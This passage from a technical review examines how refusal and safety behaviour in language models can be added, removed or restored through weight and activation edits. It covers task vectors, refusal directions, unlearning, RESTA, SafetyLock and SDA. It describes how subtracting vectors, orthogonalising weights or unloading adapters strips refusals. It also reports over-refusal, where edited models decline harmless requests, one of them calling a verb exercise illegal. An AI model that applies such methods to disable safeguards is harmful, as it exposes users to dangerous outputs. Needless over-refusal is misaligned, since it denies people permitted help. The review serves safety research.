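In ViT-L/14, the largest version, subtraction lowered accuracy by 45.8 points on the target tasks and 2.6 points on the control task. A random vector of the same size lowered target accuracy by 3.9 points. CLIP could already do these tasks fairly well before the fine-tuning, so subtraction removed some of an ability the model had from its main training. The theorem on negation had left open whether this was possible. The edited model still scored 19% on average across the eight tasks, while guessing would score about 5%. Gradient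 ascent lowered target accuracy to 3.9%, but it also lowered control accuracy to 16.3%.

In the two smaller versions, adding the vector reduced performance on the control task more than subtracting it did. ViT-B/32 lost 15 points after addition and 2.5 after subtraction. The researchers chose the vector's strength differently in each direction, which may explain part of the gap, but the result suggests that someone who adds such a vector may gain the skill and weaken others.

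Ilharco and colleagues started from the original model both when they added task vectors and when they subtracted them. Adding the full subtracted amount back to the edited model would have been uninformative, since arithmetic guarantees that this restores the original. Their experiments with several vectors at once address a harder case, in which someone has also changed the model in other ways. When they added the vectors for two tasks to the same CLIP model, it kept on average 98.9% of the accuracy of the separately fine-tuned models. With all eight vectors added, it kept 91.2%. A task vector can therefore still add its skill to a model that has other edits, at least when the edits concern different tasks.

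### Differences between two opposed models

A plain task vector records everything that fine-tuning changed, including changes that have little to do with the behaviour, such as picking up the format of the training texts. Contrastive weight steering, which Constanza Fierro and Fabien Roger introduced in 2025, uses two fine-tuned copies of a model instead of one. The first learns the behaviour, the second learns its opposite, and the vector is the difference between them:

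v = copy trained towards the behaviour − copy trained away from it

edited = original + αv

Suppose a chatbot has the weights (5, 2). A copy trained to make puns has (7, 3), and a copy trained to avoid them has (4, 3). Subtracting the second copy's weights from the first's gives v = (3, 0). Training raised the second weight by 1 in both copies, perhaps because both sets of examples were short, and the subtraction cancels that change. With α = 0.5, adding αv to the original weights gives (6.5, 2), which should produce more puns, and subtracting it gives (3.5, 2), which should produce fewer.

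A developer who wants fewer puns and one who wants more can train the same two copies of a model and get vectors that differ only in sign, because they subtract the copies in opposite orders. If subtraction works as well in practice as in theory, a safety team that publishes such a vector also publishes the vector for the opposite purpose.

Kasliwal, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *C-Δθ Circuit Restricted Weight Arithmetic for Selective Refusal*, tested the method as a way to make models refuse more. They edited Gemma 3 4B, a small open-weight model from Google, at a range of strengths and counted how often it refused unwanted and harmless requests. When the unwanted requests were for health advice, the unedited model refused 4.6% of them and 0.4% of the harmless ones. The edited model refused 47.2% and 4.2% at a strength of 1, 89.0% and 40.2% at 1.5, and 99.0% and 89.2% at 2. The stronger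 edits overshot in the protective direction, and the range of useful strengths was narrow.

#### Restricting the edit to a circuit

Kasliwal and colleagues try to widen that range with their own method, C-Δθ, which changes fewer weights. They first estimate which components, together called a circuit, contribute most to the difference between refusing and complying. They then train the two opposed copies as before, but change only the weights in the circuit, which make up less than 5% of the model. Finally, they add a multiple of the difference between the copies to the original weights. The result is an ordinary checkpoint that needs no extra processing when it runs.

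They tested six models on five categories of request: crime, hate speech, health advice, legal advice and sexual content. Before the edits, the models refused 1.0% to 64.6% of the requests they were supposed to decline in a given category. Afterwards they refused 14.2% to 92.8%. Refusals of harmless requests stayed between 0.6% and 15.8%. (The paper's text gives 12.8% as the upper end, but its main table lists 15.8% for Gemma 2 9B after the legal-advice edit.) The method worked best on crime and hate speech and much less well on health and legal advice, where acceptable and unacceptable requests look more alike.

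Restricting the edit clearly helped in some cases. On crime, a steering vector in the activations made Gemma 3 4B refuse 90.2% of harmful requests but also 68.0% of harmless ones, while C-Δθ refused 90.8% and 2.8%, respectively. In Llama 3.1 8B, an edit to the same kind of weights without the selection step refused 86.0% of harmful requests and 15.4% of harmless ones, compared with 83.6% and 2.6% for C-Δθ. Subtracting a compliant copy of the model also seems to matter. Models trained on refusals alone, without this subtraction, refused at least 93% of harmful requests, but also between 18.6% and 99.2% of harmless ones.

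The evidence that refusal happens in the circuit is weaker. As a check, Kasliwal and colleagues repeated the procedure on the components they had ranked as least relevant. In Llama 3.1 8B, this worked about 20 points worse on average. In Gemma 3 4B, the average refusal rate on harmful requests was 65% with the least relevant components and 69% with the relevant ones. However, the edit for health advice caused many more refusals of harmless requests when it used the least relevant components. They ran each experiment with only one random seed, so small differences may be noise.

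#### An inversion that remains a prediction

In an appendix on ethics, Kasliwal and colleagues warn that someone could subtract their vectors to suppress refusals, so they plan to give them only to vetted applicants. However, they report refusal rates only for models with a vector added at positive strength, so they predict this reverse effect but haven't tested it.

It is a plausible prediction. Subtracting the vector gives

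original − α(refusing copy − compliant copy) = original + α(compliant copy − refusing copy)

which is the edit that a person who wanted compliance would have made. The paper calls this an ablation of the refusal circuit, but subtraction deletes nothing. It moves the selected weights towards the compliant copy, and so remains exactly reversible.

It is harder to predict how far refusals would fall. The two copies learned opposite ways to begin an answer, and a model that begins by agreeing may still decline a sentence later. Some categories also have few refusals to suppress, since the unedited models refused at most 5.8% of the legal requests. A fair test would need a category such as hate speech, where unedited Gemma 3 4B refused 64.6% of requests, and would have to report how the model's other abilities changed at each negative strength.

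### Adding and deleting a refusal direction

Researchers have both deleted and added the same direction in a model's activations. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* covered thirteen open-weight chat models with 1.8 billion to 72 billion parameters. For each model, it tested a single direction by deleting it on 100 harmful requests and adding it on 100 harmless ones. Deletion cut the share of harmful requests that Llama 3 8B refused from 95% to 1%. With the direction added, one model refused to list verbs in the present continuous, in a response that called this illegal and unethical.

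The paper found the direction by comparing activations on harmful and harmless requests, rather than by looking at refusals, and then choosing the candidate that best controlled refusal. It leaves open whether the direction represents refusal or something like harm or danger. Before any safety training, models already showed much the same pattern along the direction, with high values for harmful requests and low values for harmless ones, so safety training apparently connected an existing distinction to a new response. If so, deleting the direction prevents the model from using a distinction it had already learned, and adding it makes the model represent every request as harmful.

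#### Why one push is enough but one deletion is not

The paper adds the direction at one layer and deletes it at every layer. Each layer of a transformer adds its output to a running total that all later layers read. Once the direction is added, it stays in that total, so adding it at one layer is enough. Deletion has to be repeated because later layers can write along the direction again.

Suppose four layers each add 2 to the refusal component of this total, so that it ends at 8. Adding 5 after the second layer makes it end at 13. Setting it to zero after the second layer makes it end at 4, because the third and fourth layers still add their 2. To keep it at zero, someone would have to delete it after every layer. (In a real model the later layers would also respond to the change, so the sums would be less neat.)

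In the paper's appendix, subtracting the vector at a single layer reduced refusals about as much as deleting the direction everywhere, so the result does not mean that refusals are easier to add than to remove. The asymmetry is between adding or subtracting a constant and deleting a component.

In all thirteen models, prediction error on the model's own answers to harmless instructions was higher with subtraction than with deletion. In Llama 3 8B, it rose from 0.195 to 0.213 with deletion and to 0.441 with subtraction. To see why, suppose that the refusal component averages 7 for harmful requests and 3 for harmless ones. Subtracting 4 moves the harmful requests to 3, so the model treats them as harmless, but it also moves the harmless ones to −1, a value that rarely occurs in normal use. A steering vector can therefore be run in reverse, but a strength that suits one kind of prompt can be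 wrong for another.

Both of these experiments start from an unmodified model, so neither reverses an earlier edit. The work that Marshall and colleagues discuss comes closest, since adding the direction back after deleting it made refusals reappear.

#### More than one refusal direction

Later work complicates the idea that a single direction controls refusal. Steering along any of the eleven directions in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* had much the same effect, so a vector that works both ways is not thereby shown to be the mechanism the model normally uses.

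The original experiments showed signs of this. The researchers edited the weights of Llama 2 7B so that the model could no longer write along the refusal direction. Without a system prompt (the standing instructions that a developer places before a conversation), the edited model gave harmful answers to 79.9% of test requests. With its default system prompt, which asks for safe and ethical answers, it did so for 22.6%, so it must have had some other way to act on the instruction. The same prompt made little difference to two edited Qwen models, and the researchers could not explain why the two model families differed.

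The circuit experiments also suggest that different kinds of refusal use some of the same components. Kasliwal and colleagues found that the circuits for any two of their five categories in Llama 3.1 8B shared more than half of their components. The vector they made from crime prompts alone raised the model's refusal rate from 75.0% to 95.2% on a separate test covering 44 categories.

So someone who wants to restore refusals probably doesn't need the exact direction that an earlier edit deleted, because a related one may work. Also, an artifact that a developer labels as controlling one kind of refusal may affect many others when applied with the opposite sign. Nobody has yet measured how broad this effect is for the circuit vectors.

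### Unlearning towards a chosen concept

The same idea extends from files to training procedures. RMU moves a model's activations on forget-set texts towards a random point. Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond forgetting*, asked what would happen if the direction were meaningful. They trained models on the WMDP forget sets for biology and cybersecurity, but replaced the random direction with one for a concept such as truthfulness, positive sentiment or refusal. For a forget-set text with original activation h₀ and a concept direction u of length one, the training aimed at one of two targets:

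addition: h₀ + cu

ablation: h₀ − c(uᵀh₀)u

The first adds a fixed amount of the concept, and the second subtracts c times the amount already present. As in RMU, another loss term limits changes to the model's behavior on ordinary text.

Adding the refusal direction made the models refuse more often, and ablating it made them refuse less often. The models also became worse at the hazardous subjects. With the direction added, Llama 3 8B refused all the harmless test instructions, up from 3.8%. With it ablated, the model refused 1.9% of the harmful ones, down from 98.1%. Random directions barely changed either figure. Llama's score on WMDP's hazardous-knowledge questions fell from 58.7% to 31.8% with addition and to 38.4% with ablation, where guessing would give 25%. Zephyr 7B, another open-weight model, showed the same changes in refusal, but smaller. Its refusals of harmless instructions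 rose from 8.6% to 37.5%, and its refusals of harmful ones fell from 90.3% to 49.0%.

A developer who tested only for hazardous knowledge could therefore publish a model that passed as unlearned but had also lost its refusals. Ordinary RMU is unlikely to remove refusals by accident, because it uses a random direction. Dang and colleagues prove that in a space with many dimensions, a random direction is almost certainly nearly perpendicular to the direction of any particular concept. For 4,096 dimensions, their bound gives at least a 98.8% chance that the cosine similarity between the two is between -0.05 and 0.05. A random direction can still damage a model, though. In one test, it left Mistral 7B unable to give a valid answer to 93% of the questions about positive sentences.

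The paper also compared unlearning with ordinary steering. Adding the truthfulness direction while the model ran, without any unlearning training, changed how truthfully it answered but did not selectively lower its score on hazardous knowledge. The training therefore causes the forgetting, and the choice of direction determines which other behaviour changes along with it.

#### What the two signs did

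"Ablation" is a misleading name in these experiments, because the formula deletes the component only at c = 1, and the truthfulness tests used a c of 50 or 60. At those values, the target had a component 49 or 59 times as large as the original, with the opposite sign. The models may never have reached that target, but the training pushed them far beyond deletion. On multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions, Zephyr's accuracy rose from 39.0% to 44.9% with addition and fell to 26.1% with ablation.

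Sentiment should be the clearest test of a sign change, since the direction from negative to positive is exactly the reverse of the direction from positive to negative. Adding the negative-to-positive direction raised the share of negative sentences that Zephyr labelled positive from 13.3% to 44.9%. Adding the opposite direction raised the share of positive sentences it labelled negative from 4.3% to 26.5%. These results suggest two-way control, but some of the change could be general confusion about the task, because the main results report each sign only on the sentences that it was likely to make the model get wrong.

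The ablation results for sentiment are less convincing. Replacing u with −u doesn't change the ablation, because u appears twice in the formula and the minus signs cancel. Dang and colleagues nevertheless present ablation along u and −u as separate interventions, one that makes the model more positive and one that makes it more negative. For Zephyr, the two resulting models have identical scores on general and hazardous knowledge, as one would expect if the edits were the same. That edit made the model worse at judging sentiment overall, and it called 53.2% of negative sentences positive and 28.2% of positive sentences negative.

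#### Skills that a prompt can also bring out

Some of the concepts were instructions for a task. In one test, Dang and colleagues gave models the name of a country with no hint that they should reply with the capital. Zephyr replied with the capital 24.6% of the time. The researchers then derived a direction by comparing these bare prompts with prompts that included the word "Capital", and used it as the unlearning target. The resulting model answered 69.0% of the bare prompts correctly. Mistral 7B improved from 11.9% to 70.4%.

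Neither model learned any geography from this, since the original versions both scored 91.5% when the prompt included the word "Capital". The direction was an imperfect substitute for a missing instruction. The same holds for antonyms, where the direction raised Zephyr's score from 6.1% to 39.0%, but the original model scored 74.4% when the prompt stated the task.

Results on arithmetic problems were more mixed. Qwen 2.5 7B solved 10.1% of school mathematics questions from a bare prompt and 81.8% after seeing five worked examples. With a direction derived from those examples as the target, it solved 47.2% from the bare prompt. With the direction ablated, it solved only 1.4% even with the examples in the prompt. In one case, on a harder variant of the questions, a direction for step-by-step reasoning raised the score to 20.7%, which was above the 11.4% the original model scored when asked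 to reason step by step but well below the 59.4% it reached with five examples. Zephyr, which is weaker at mathematics, gained at most 1.6 points on either set.

These gains also came with a drop in Qwen's general-knowledge score, from 71.8% to 58.7% in the five-example experiment. In the same experiment, its hazardous-knowledge score fell only to 41.6%. Dang and colleagues say their results do not establish that arbitrary concepts or capabilities can be controlled reliably. They also acknowledge that their models may only be masking the forgotten knowledge. But hazardous-knowledge scores fell both when refusal was added and when it was ablated, so changing the target did not bring that knowledge back.

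### From behaviour to knowledge

A model can go from refusing nearly always to refusing nearly never with hardly any change in its knowledge, so the refusal experiments are weak evidence that a removed capability would return as easily as a removed refusal. With the refusal direction deleted, Llama 3 70B scored 79.8% on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, compared with 79.9% before, and 90.8% on school mathematics, compared with 91.2%. Kasliwal and colleagues increased refusals instead, and MMLU scores in their two main models stayed within 1.5 points of the originals.

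The exception in the refusal experiments was TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. All thirteen models did worse on it after deletion. Many of its questions concern conspiracies and stereotypes, and a model that no longer refuses such questions may also stop correcting the user. The drop is more likely to reflect a change in how the models answer than a loss of facts.

Scores on knowledge tests can also rise without the model gaining knowledge. In Kasliwal and colleagues' tests, Gemma 2 9B scored 33.4% on MMLU before any edit, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. After an edit that made it refuse more sexual content, it scored 41.0%. The edit is very unlikely to have taught the model law or chemistry, but it may have made the model more likely to give its answer in the expected form. An experimenter who saw a score fall after subtracting a vector and rise after adding it would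 have to rule out a similar change in answer format.

A direction with 4,096 components takes up about 8 kilobytes at the precision models commonly use. That is equivalent to a few pages of plain text, which is too small to contain the details of a technical subject, so applying the direction with either sign won't supply knowledge the model lacks. It can, however, make the model use details already in its weights, as in the test with capital cities, so a small file may still be a serious risk if an earlier edit only suppressed the knowledge.

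A task vector is different because it can be as large as the model and records what the model learned from examples. The image experiments of Ilharco and colleagues are the best evidence here that one artifact can raise and lower a skill. Adding the vectors raised ViT-L/14's accuracy from 64.8% to 94.0%, and subtracting them lowered it to 19.0%. The increase reflects real learning from labelled pictures, but recognising traffic signs is quite different from knowing a body of facts. None of these studies ran a closer test, which would fine-tune a language model on a subject, subtract the resulting vector from one copy and add it to another at several strengths, and then ask questions that did not appear in the training texts.

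Such a test might well find less overshoot than the toxicity and refusal experiments did. Those experiments measured how often a model does something it can already do, and that rate can keep rising until it reaches 100%. But once a model reliably gives the right capital for Japan, adding more of the vector can't make the answer more correct, and it may start to damage other answers, much as the stronger refusal vectors made Gemma 3 4B decline harmless requests. Adding an artifact can take a model beyond its original knowledge only if the artifact comes from training on something the model had not already learned.

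## Experiments that restore refusals after they were lost

Most of the experiments on refusal directions began with an unmodified model. But a fine-tuned model that a company downloads from a public site may already have lost some of its refusals, and there may be no record of how. Three methods try to repair such models using a file made from the aligned model, the version that its developer trained to refuse harmful requests. RESTA adds a weight difference, SafetyLock adds vectors to the activations, and Han and Takahashi's Safety Direction Adapter (SDA) amplifies the layers' output along a safety direction.

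### RESTA: adding a weight difference

Bhardwaj, Do and Poria (2024), in *Language Models are Homer Simpson!*, wanted a vector that contained a model's safety training and nothing else. Comparing the model before and after alignment wouldn't give them this, because alignment also makes a model more helpful. Instead, they fine-tuned the aligned model to comply with harmful requests and subtracted the result:

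δ = aligned − compliant copy

repaired = fine-tuned + γδ

The safety vector δ is the negative of a task vector for harmful compliance. *SafeMERGE* (2025), which rebuilt RESTA as a baseline for another method, likewise describes it as negating a harmful fine-tune. The vector therefore has the usual weakness that subtracting it from the aligned model gives the compliant copy.

Suppose the aligned model has the weights (5, 2) and the compliant copy has (3, 2). The difference, δ, is (2, 0). Someone fine-tunes the aligned model on recipes and gets (4, 6). The second weight now holds the cooking skill, and the first has drifted towards compliance. Adding 0.5δ gives (5, 6), which restores the first weight and keeps the cooking skill. If the first weight had drifted only to 4.8, the same addition would raise it to 5.8, overshooting the original 5. Nobody knows the size of the drift in a real model,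 and Bhardwaj and colleagues set the multiplier, γ, to 0.5 throughout.

RESTA, which adds a safety vector to a fine-tuned model's weights, was tested on Llama 2 7B after fine-tuning on five harmless datasets covering general instructions in English, Chinese and Hindi, plus code and mathematics. On a test of harmful questions created for the study, the aligned model gave unsafe answers 2.2% of the time. Fine-tuning every weight raised this to 22.2% on average, and RESTA lowered it to 4.7%. Fine-tuning with adapters raised it to 33.6%, and RESTA lowered it to 13.2%. Some of the test's questions were also used to make the safety vector, so results on other tests are better evidence. On one other test, RESTA cut unsafe answers from 10.6% to 1.5% after full fine-tuning, which matched the aligned model, and from 18.2% to 5.9% after fine-tuning with adapters.

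The repair lowered task performance by about 0.5% after full fine-tuning and 2.4% with adapters. These tests don't show whether the repaired models also refused more harmless questions.

### SafetyLock: steering at run time

In *Locking Down the Finetuned LLMs Safety*, Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2024) trained a simple classifier on each attention head's activations to tell safe responses from unsafe ones, and kept the few dozen heads whose classifiers worked best. For each of these heads, they subtracted the average activation on unsafe responses from the average on safe ones. Their method, SafetyLock, adds the resulting vectors to the fine-tuned model's activations as it runs, or builds them permanently into its biases.

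The method depends on these directions staying roughly the same during fine-tuning. Zhu and colleagues found that they barely changed in Llama 3 8B, even when the fine-tuning data was explicitly harmful. After such fine-tuning, the model gave the most harmful grade of answer to 70.0% of test requests, and SafetyLock reduced this to 3.3%. SafetyLock also worked against four kinds of prompt written to get around refusals. The most successful of these worked 98% of the time on a fine-tuned model without SafetyLock and 2% with it. The model still answered 98.1% of ordinary instructions normally, down from 99.4%.

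### SDA: amplifying a safety direction

Han and Takahashi make their adapter in three steps. First, they find a direction in the usual way, by subtracting the aligned model's average activation on harmless prompts from its average on harmful ones. In the main version they do this separately for each layer and scale each result to length one. Second, for each matrix W that writes to the model's running total, they calculate

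ΔW = λv(vᵀW)

where v is the layer's direction and λ the strength. Third, they store these changes as an adapter and add it to any fine-tuned relative of the aligned model. Making the directions takes a minute or two for a small model, and the relatives need no further training.

The formula is the same as for weight orthogonalisation, but with a plus sign instead of a minus and, in the main version, a smaller strength. In the earlier example, v = (1, 0) and the matrix has rows (2, 5) and (1, 3). With λ = 0.2, the adapter adds (0.4, 1) to the first row, making it (2.4, 6), so the layer's output along v is 20% larger.

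If someone had fully orthogonalised the matrix along the same direction, its first row would be (0, 0). The adapter would still add (0.4, 1), because its numbers come from the aligned model, and so would restore a fifth of the missing row. Setting λ to 1 would restore the whole row, exactly inverting the removal. In practice, the person who removed the refusals probably used a somewhat different direction, and Han and Takahashi set λ to 0.2 for small models and 0.4 for larger ones in the main version.

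Multiplying a component by a constant affects harmless requests differently from adding a constant to it. Suppose a model refuses when its refusal component reaches 5, and fine-tuning has left a harmful request at 4 and a harmless one at 1. Adding 2 moves them to 6 and 3, while multiplying by 1.5 moves them to 6 and 1.5. Both restore the refusal, but adding brings the harmless request much closer to being refused.

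### The three methods on the same models

Han and Takahashi compared the three methods on eight relatives of Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, using the same prompts and judges. Scores run from 0 to 100, and higher is better, so a high score for harmless requests means few unnecessary refusals. The table shows averages over the eight models and includes the aligned model for reference.

| Condition | Safety | Cyber misuse | Harmless requests | General ability | Average |
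|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned model | 55.8 | 61.0 | 27.4 | 16.9 | 40.2 |
| Fine-tuned, no repair | 50.9 | 56.1 | 30.0 | 7.3 | 36.1 |
| With SafetyLock | 56.6 | 60.7 | 16.2 | 1.1 | 33.6 |
| With RESTA | 56.7 | 58.4 | 31.6 | 6.8 | 38.4 |
| With SDA | 59.3 | 59.1 | 27.9 | 7.3 | 38.4 |

SDA, RESTA and SafetyLock all raised safety above the aligned model's level. SDA raised it most but lost about two points on harmless requests. RESTA raised safety less but improved slightly on harmless requests, so a company worried about annoying its users might reasonably prefer it. SafetyLock lost nearly half of the harmless-request score.

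This looks very different from the 98.1% that Zhu and colleagues reported, partly because they tested with ordinary instructions, whereas Han and Takahashi used many harmless requests that sound dangerous. SafetyLock's constant push may also be too strong for such a small model, since Han and Takahashi fixed the strength of both rival methods in advance without tuning it.

The general-ability scores are a poor measure of knowledge. They average MMLU with a test of hard reasoning, and a model that guessed at random on MMLU and failed every reasoning question would score about 12.5. The fine-tuned models scored 7.3, so many of their answers must have failed for reasons other than a lack of knowledge, such as not choosing one of the options.

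Two of the eight models account for about four-fifths of the average loss of safety. One is the original Llama 3.2 1B from before instruction training, which scored 17.5 points below the aligned model but never had that model's safety training to lose. The other, a model fine-tuned on a content-safety dataset, lost 14.2 points. One of the remaining six was already safer than the aligned model.

#### Where the adapter made models worse

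SDA lowered the four-score average of three of the eight models by 1.1 to 2.0 points. For one of them, Han and Takahashi traced the problem to the harmless prompts used to find the direction. Many of these prompts sound dangerous, so subtracting their average pushed the adapter away from answering such requests. When they used general instructions instead, the model's score on harmless requests rose by 1.2 points rather than falling by 4.8, and its average rose by 0.5 rather than falling by 1.8. The same substitution improved a Qwen model's score on harmless requests but cut its safety gain from 4.6 points to 1.6.

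The trade-off was worst with an older method of making the adapter, which uses one direction for all layers at full strength. Across four models related to Qwen3 1.7B, it raised safety from 64.7 to 77.0 and resistance to cyber misuse from 60.1 to 86.8. But the score for harmless requests fell from 26.3 to 4.6, so the models refused nearly everything that sounded suspicious. The main version raised safety only to 68.2 and lowered the harmless-request score only to 24.4.

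#### Larger models

SDA raised the average safety score of four relatives of Llama 3.1 8B from 66.0 to 67.2. Their starting average was already above the aligned model's 64.6, so on average they had no lost safety to restore. Resistance to cyber misuse rose from 66.6 to 70.5, still short of the aligned model's 74.9, and the score for harmless requests fell from 31.3 to 26.9.

With the adapter, the safety score for four relatives of Qwen3.5 27B rose from 52.7 to 58.3, above the aligned model's 55.0. But their score on harmless requests fell from 41.1 to 33.5 and general ability fell from 43.0 to 40.5, so their overall average fell. Four of the eight larger models had a lower overall average with the adapter than without it. One of these was a guardrail model that scored 11.9 points higher on safety than its aligned relative before the adapter was added.

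### Models whose refusals someone removed on purpose

Most of the models in these experiments lost their refusals as a side effect of learning something else, but four of Han and Takahashi's models had them removed on purpose. The table shows how far each had fallen below its aligned relative and how its four-score average changed with SDA.

| Model | Safety lost before repair | Average lost before repair | Change in average with SDA |
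|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B "Abliterated" | 1.9 | 1.3 | +1.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B "Uncensored" | −3.8 (a gain) | 1.2 | −0.8 |
| Qwen3.5 27B "Abliterated" | 6.4 | 4.7 | −2.3 |
| Qwen3.5 27B "Jailbreak" | 0.3 | 3.8 | +2.0 |

The changes cancel out, so they give no evidence that SDA reliably restores refusals that were deliberately removed. But each change combines all four scores, so a rise in unnecessary refusals could hide a gain in safety.

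The system prompt may be one reason that models advertised as having no refusals lost surprisingly little safety. Han and Takahashi used the same prompt to instruct every model to decline unsafe requests politely. In the original work on refusal directions, a similar prompt made an edited Llama 2 7B give far fewer harmful answers. The 1B model may therefore have been refusing because of the prompt, which would leave the adapter little to restore. A fair test would use models that comply with most harmful requests under the test's own conditions.

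Zhu and colleagues had such models because they did the fine-tuning on harmful examples themselves. SafetyLock cut the success rate of harmful requests from 62.3% to 3.5% even in a model fine-tuned on 10,000 harmful examples. But this kind of fine-tuning left the safety directions in place, whereas weight orthogonalisation stops the layers from writing along one of them. SafetyLock adds its vectors just before the matrix that writes a head's output to the running total. In an orthogonalised model, that matrix would remove any part of their effect along the refusal direction. SafetyLock could then restore refusals only through the other directions its vectors affect, which Zhu and colleagues did not test.

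### More refusals without the original judgement

A repaired model can refuse as often as the original aligned model but refuse different requests. If each refuses 56 of 100 harmful requests, they may have as few as 12 refusals in common. To show that a repair restored the original pattern of refusals, researchers would need to compare the two models' answers to each request, including harmless ones.

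Refusing and recognising harm also appear to be separate processes inside a model. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found a direction for each in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*. Steering along the harmfulness direction can make a model treat a harmless instruction as harmful. Steering along the refusal direction tends to make it refuse without changing its assessment of the request, so it may refuse something it represents as harmless.

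Researchers choose refusal directions in a similar way. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) accepts a direction only if adding it makes the model refuse consistently, even when the prompt is harmless. A direction that passes this test can produce refusals, but it can't be how the model distinguishes requests it should refuse from those it should answer. SDA's direction comes from comparing harmful prompts with harmless ones, so it may contain both a signal that produces refusals and one that marks requests as harmful.

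Encouragingly, a model that has lost its refusals can often still recognise harmful requests. Zhao and colleagues report that fine-tuning a model to accept harmful requests barely changes its internal representation of which requests are harmful. Such a model may only need its refusals reconnected to that representation. *HARC* (2026) describes a fine-tuning method that couples the harmfulness and refusal directions, which seems a more promising way to restore judgement than raising the refusal rate for all requests.

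#### Copying the aligned model's weights

Copying some of an aligned model's weights into an unaligned model can restore refusals. In *Localizing Safety Alignment*, Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026) did this with two pairs of models and tested the hybrids on harmful requests that the aligned model refused and the unaligned one answered. In the first pair, copying the feed-forward weights, which process each word or word fragment separately, restored 19, 17 and 27 refusals out of 30 on three tests. Copying the attention weights restored 5, 2 and 10.

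They also chose 30 harmless requests that the aligned model had wrongly refused and the other model had answered. The hybrid with the feed-forward weights refused 11 of them, so some of the aligned model's mistakes returned with its refusals. This didn't happen in the second pair, but there were only five harmless requests to test.

Copying more of the aligned model didn't always bring a hybrid closer to it. Zong and colleagues added groups of feed-forward weights one at a time, choosing the most helpful group at each step. In five of six such searches, adding another group sometimes reduced the number of refusals. The copied weights were trained together with the rest of the aligned model, but in a hybrid they are combined with different weights.

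Adapters don't restore the old mechanism either. In their twelve small models, Han and Takahashi found that fine-tuning had changed the weights along the aligned model's refusal direction no more than along a random one. Fine-tuning evidently weakened refusals in some other way, and the adapter compensates for the damage without undoing it. This also makes the adapter's effect hard to predict. With SDA, the average rose by 6.5 points for a model whose refusal direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.18 with the aligned model's, but fell by 1.8 points for one with a similarity of 0.98.

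### How reliable the measurements are

The safety gains depend on which models grade the answers. Han and Takahashi had three language models label each answer and used the majority label. All three agreed on only 22.4% of answers. Each judge chose between two labels, such as "refusal" and "accept", and one pair of judges agreed on 36.2% of answers, less than the 50% expected if both had chosen at random.

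By majority vote of three judges, SDA raised the safety of the Llama 1B relatives by 8.5 points. The largest judge's labels alone gave a gain of 12.1 points, and those of each of the other two gave a change of −0.1, though these single-judge figures leave out two of the eight models. For the Qwen 1.7B relatives, the majority vote gave a gain of 3.5 points, but one judge's labels gave a loss of 22. In some cases the label changed from acceptance to refusal even though the two answers began almost identically. The 2.6-point gap between SDA and RESTA is therefore too small to rank the two methods on safety.

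The test prompts were different from the prompts used to find the directions, but they also came from the same benchmarks, so the gains may be smaller on unfamiliar kinds of request. The direct comparison with RESTA and SafetyLock covers only models with about a billion weights, far smaller than the ones most people use.

Han and Takahashi also did not test adaptive attacks, in which someone keeps adjusting a prompt until it gets past the patched model. Their fixed prompts represent casual users better than determined attackers.

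An attacker who has the weights can remove the restored refusals without a prompt. SDA is built to be detachable, so that a company can compare a model with and without it and withdraw it if it causes trouble. An owner who wants fewer refusals can therefore unload it, or subtract it if it has been merged into the weights. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge a similar weakness in SafetyLock. They call its mechanism symmetric, because someone with access to the weights or activations could work out how to reverse it. Han and Takahashi plan to release their adapters in stages after a misuse review, but they measured protection only against people who can do no more than send the model text.

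## Experiments that retrain a model after removal

Someone who downloads an unlearned model can train it further, even if they have neither the original weights nor any file left over from the edit. In a relearning experiment, researchers remove some knowledge from a model, fine-tune it on a little data, and test how much of the knowledge returns.

If the retraining data contains the test answers, a good score may reflect what the model learned from that data rather than knowledge that survived removal. The speed of relearning is also hard to interpret without a comparison model that never had the knowledge. For example, *Hallucination-Guided Unlearning* (2026) reports that its method delayed a 90% recovery from 290 training steps to 820. The new method therefore seems to resist relearning better than the old one, but a model that had never known the material might take 900 steps or 9,000,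 so the result doesn't show how much knowledge remained.

### Testing on facts that the training left out

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, avoid this problem by training on some of the removed facts and testing on others. Suppose a model can give the birth years of ten unrelated people, and a developer makes it unlearn all ten. The researchers fine-tune it on eight of them and test it on the other two. The eight birth years don't help predict the other two, so if the model now answers correctly, those two must have remained in its weights after unlearning.

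If unlearning left all ten facts in the model and only gave it a general tendency not to use them, training on eight can bring back the other two by weakening that tendency.

Deeb and Roger define complete removal in terms of information. If Y is the answer to a question, θ the original weights and U the unlearning method, removal is complete when

I(U(θ); Y) = 0

which means that the unlearned weights reveal nothing about the answer. Their example is the founding of the World Health Organization in 1948. If it had happened in 1949 instead, the unlearned weights should look no different, apart from random variation in training. A high score on held-out facts shows that some information survived. A low score is weaker evidence of removal, because a method might hide each fact in a different part of the model, and retraining on some would then not expose the rest.

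The design requires that learning some of the facts doesn't help a model guess the others. Deeb and Roger therefore filtered WMDP, because several of its questions cover the same information and some test skills. They also tested the design on randomly generated names and birth years. In one check, they took a model that had never seen the names and trained it on four-fifths of them. It scored 31.2% on the rest, compared with 25% for guessing. That score was the best of several training runs, so luck may explain some of the difference.

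For the second check, they built a model that was certain to contain hidden facts. They trained it on the birth years by changing only the first half of its layers, then used unlearning on some of those years by changing only the second half. Accuracy on the unlearned years fell from 98% to 35%, and retraining on a portion of them raised accuracy on the rest to 83%. The test can therefore detect hidden facts, at least in this artificial case.

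A control model can serve the same purpose when the facts are not independent. Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026), in *Distance Is Not Enough*, used TOFU's fictitious authors and, as a control, a small Llama model that had never trained on the authors to be forgotten. They trained the control and several unlearned models briefly on the same texts about both forgotten and retained authors, then scored from 0 to 1 how much of the forgotten answers each could reproduce. The control's score rose from 0.064 to 0.071, compared with 0.105 to 0.742 for a model unlearned with RMU and 0.086 to 0.401 for one unlearned with gradient ascent. The training was evidently too brief to teach the facts to a model that lacked them, so nearly all of the increase in the other two must be recovery. Training on texts about retained authors alone still raised the RMU model's score to 0.412 and left the control's at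 0.063.

### Knowledge from pretraining and knowledge from fine-tuning

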